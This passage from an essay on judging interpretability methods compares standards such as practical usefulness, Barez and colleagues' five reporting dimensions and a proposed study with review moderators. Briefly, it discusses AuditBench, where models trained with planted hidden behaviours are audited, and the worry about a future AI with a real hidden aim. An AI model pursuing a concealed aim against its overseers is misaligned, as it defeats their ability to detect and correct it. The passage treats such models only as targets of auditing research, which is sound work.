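In AuditBench, the most successful tools made the model produce revealing text without explaining how the model worked. A company that only wants to find the fault doesn't need that explanation, but a researcher who wants to know how the model produces the behaviour would still have to study its internals.

An action can also succeed when the finding behind it is wrong. Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that edits to a model's facts can succeed in layers far from those that causal tracing picks out. A successful application supports an explanation only if it would probably have failed had the explanation been false. In a good test, researchers would therefore also try an action based on a rival explanation.

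A result on one task may also not apply to the next. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A developer who had tested only the easier models would have chosen tools that were little help with the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that nobody knows which of their models most resemble a future AI with a real hidden aim. The planted behaviours came from narrow training, which may leave traces that are easier to find. Similarly, success on Google DeepMind's proxy tasks with today's models may not carry over to the problem those tasks stand in for.

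A practical standard could also discourage research whose uses nobody can foresee. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before developing them. David Bau makes a similar case for curiosity-driven research. Orgad and colleagues largely agree with him. They want researchers to track what their findings make possible, without requiring every study to have an immediate use.

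Google DeepMind still allows exploratory projects but advises researchers to limit the time they spend and to validate what they learn on a proxy task. This sensibly avoids wasting years on a mistaken idea, but a time limit favours findings that prove useful quickly. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, rejects the compromise and says researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measured result. That choice is too stark, because a researcher can use a practical test to check an explanation without making the test score the goal.

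Orgad and colleagues also respond to doubts about whether the standard is achievable. They concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives, but they think it is too early to dismiss a young field. Their criteria at least provide a way to test for such an advantage. If interpretability methods repeatedly perform worse than prompting in these comparisons, supporters of interpretability will find it harder to blame the choice of task.

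### Reporting several scores side by side

Barez and colleagues propose reporting results on five dimensions instead of choosing a single standard:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named components account for? | Share of inputs on which they have a meaningful effect |
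| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when they are switched off |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in predicting the model or fixing its errors |

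They ask researchers to report all five, including unfavourable results, and to compare each method with baselines such as random directions in the activations. This would have prevented a misleading conclusion about the indirect-object circuit, where a simpler version was more faithful but less complete.

The individual scores still depend on researchers' choices. For example, specificity measures whether switching off some components affects the target behaviour more than others:

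specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours

All effects count as positive numbers. Suppose the effect is 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on each of four controls. Specificity is then 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. Adding four more controls with the same effect lowers specificity to 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43, even though the components have not changed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not uniquely correct, that thresholds can be arbitrary and that scores depend on the task.

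Their human dimension includes forward simulation, which can be a poor guide to people's decisions. Their other measure, whether people fix more errors with the explanation than without it, is closer to the practical standard. They admit that human studies are expensive, and researchers short of money may skip this dimension first.

Five scores describe an explanation better than one, but choosing between two explanations also requires specifying a task, because the task determines how much each score matters. An engineer who plans to delete the features a method finds needs to know whether it finds the same ones on every run, while a moderator may not care. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's framework specifies a task, but a single measure of decision quality would not show why an explanation failed, so the two proposals work better together than as alternatives.

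### One set of explanations, three tests

Colin and colleagues scored heat maps by deletion and by how much they helped people. Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons by prediction and by intervention. Neither study applied all three standards to the same explanations. Doing so would show whether the automated scores can predict practical success.

One difficulty is that a heat map names inputs while a circuit names internal parts. An SAE feature can provide both. Suppose the travel website's model uses SAE features to classify a review as fake, and each explanation gives a feature's label and highlights the words that activate it. The researchers could then test every explanation in three ways:

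1. Delete the highlighted words and measure the change in the model's verdict.
2. Switch off the feature, leave the words in place and measure the change again.
3. Show the explanation to moderators and compare their decisions with those of moderators who see only the verdict.

Some versions should be deliberately wrong, with random features or labels taken from other features. This would guarantee that the versions vary widely in faithfulness and would provide placebos. The researchers could then calculate how well each automated score predicts the moderators' improvement.

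The study would have to be large but feasible. With 50 versions, a correlation above about 0.28 would be statistically significant. If moderators are right about 70% of the time, 1,000 independent judgements per version would give a margin of error of about 4 points on each improvement. That is 50,000 judgements, or 50 from each of 1,000 people, plus a control group. Colin and colleagues recruited about as many people. Because one person's judgements are not fully independent, the study would need somewhat more judgements than this.

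The moderators should also judge a second set of reviews where the model's usual clues no longer work, for example because writers of fake reviews have learned to avoid them. If the intervention score predicted improvement only on this set, ordinary user studies would miss a benefit of faithful explanations. If neither automated score predicted improvement on either set, a developer would have no reason to use those scores to choose explanations for moderators.
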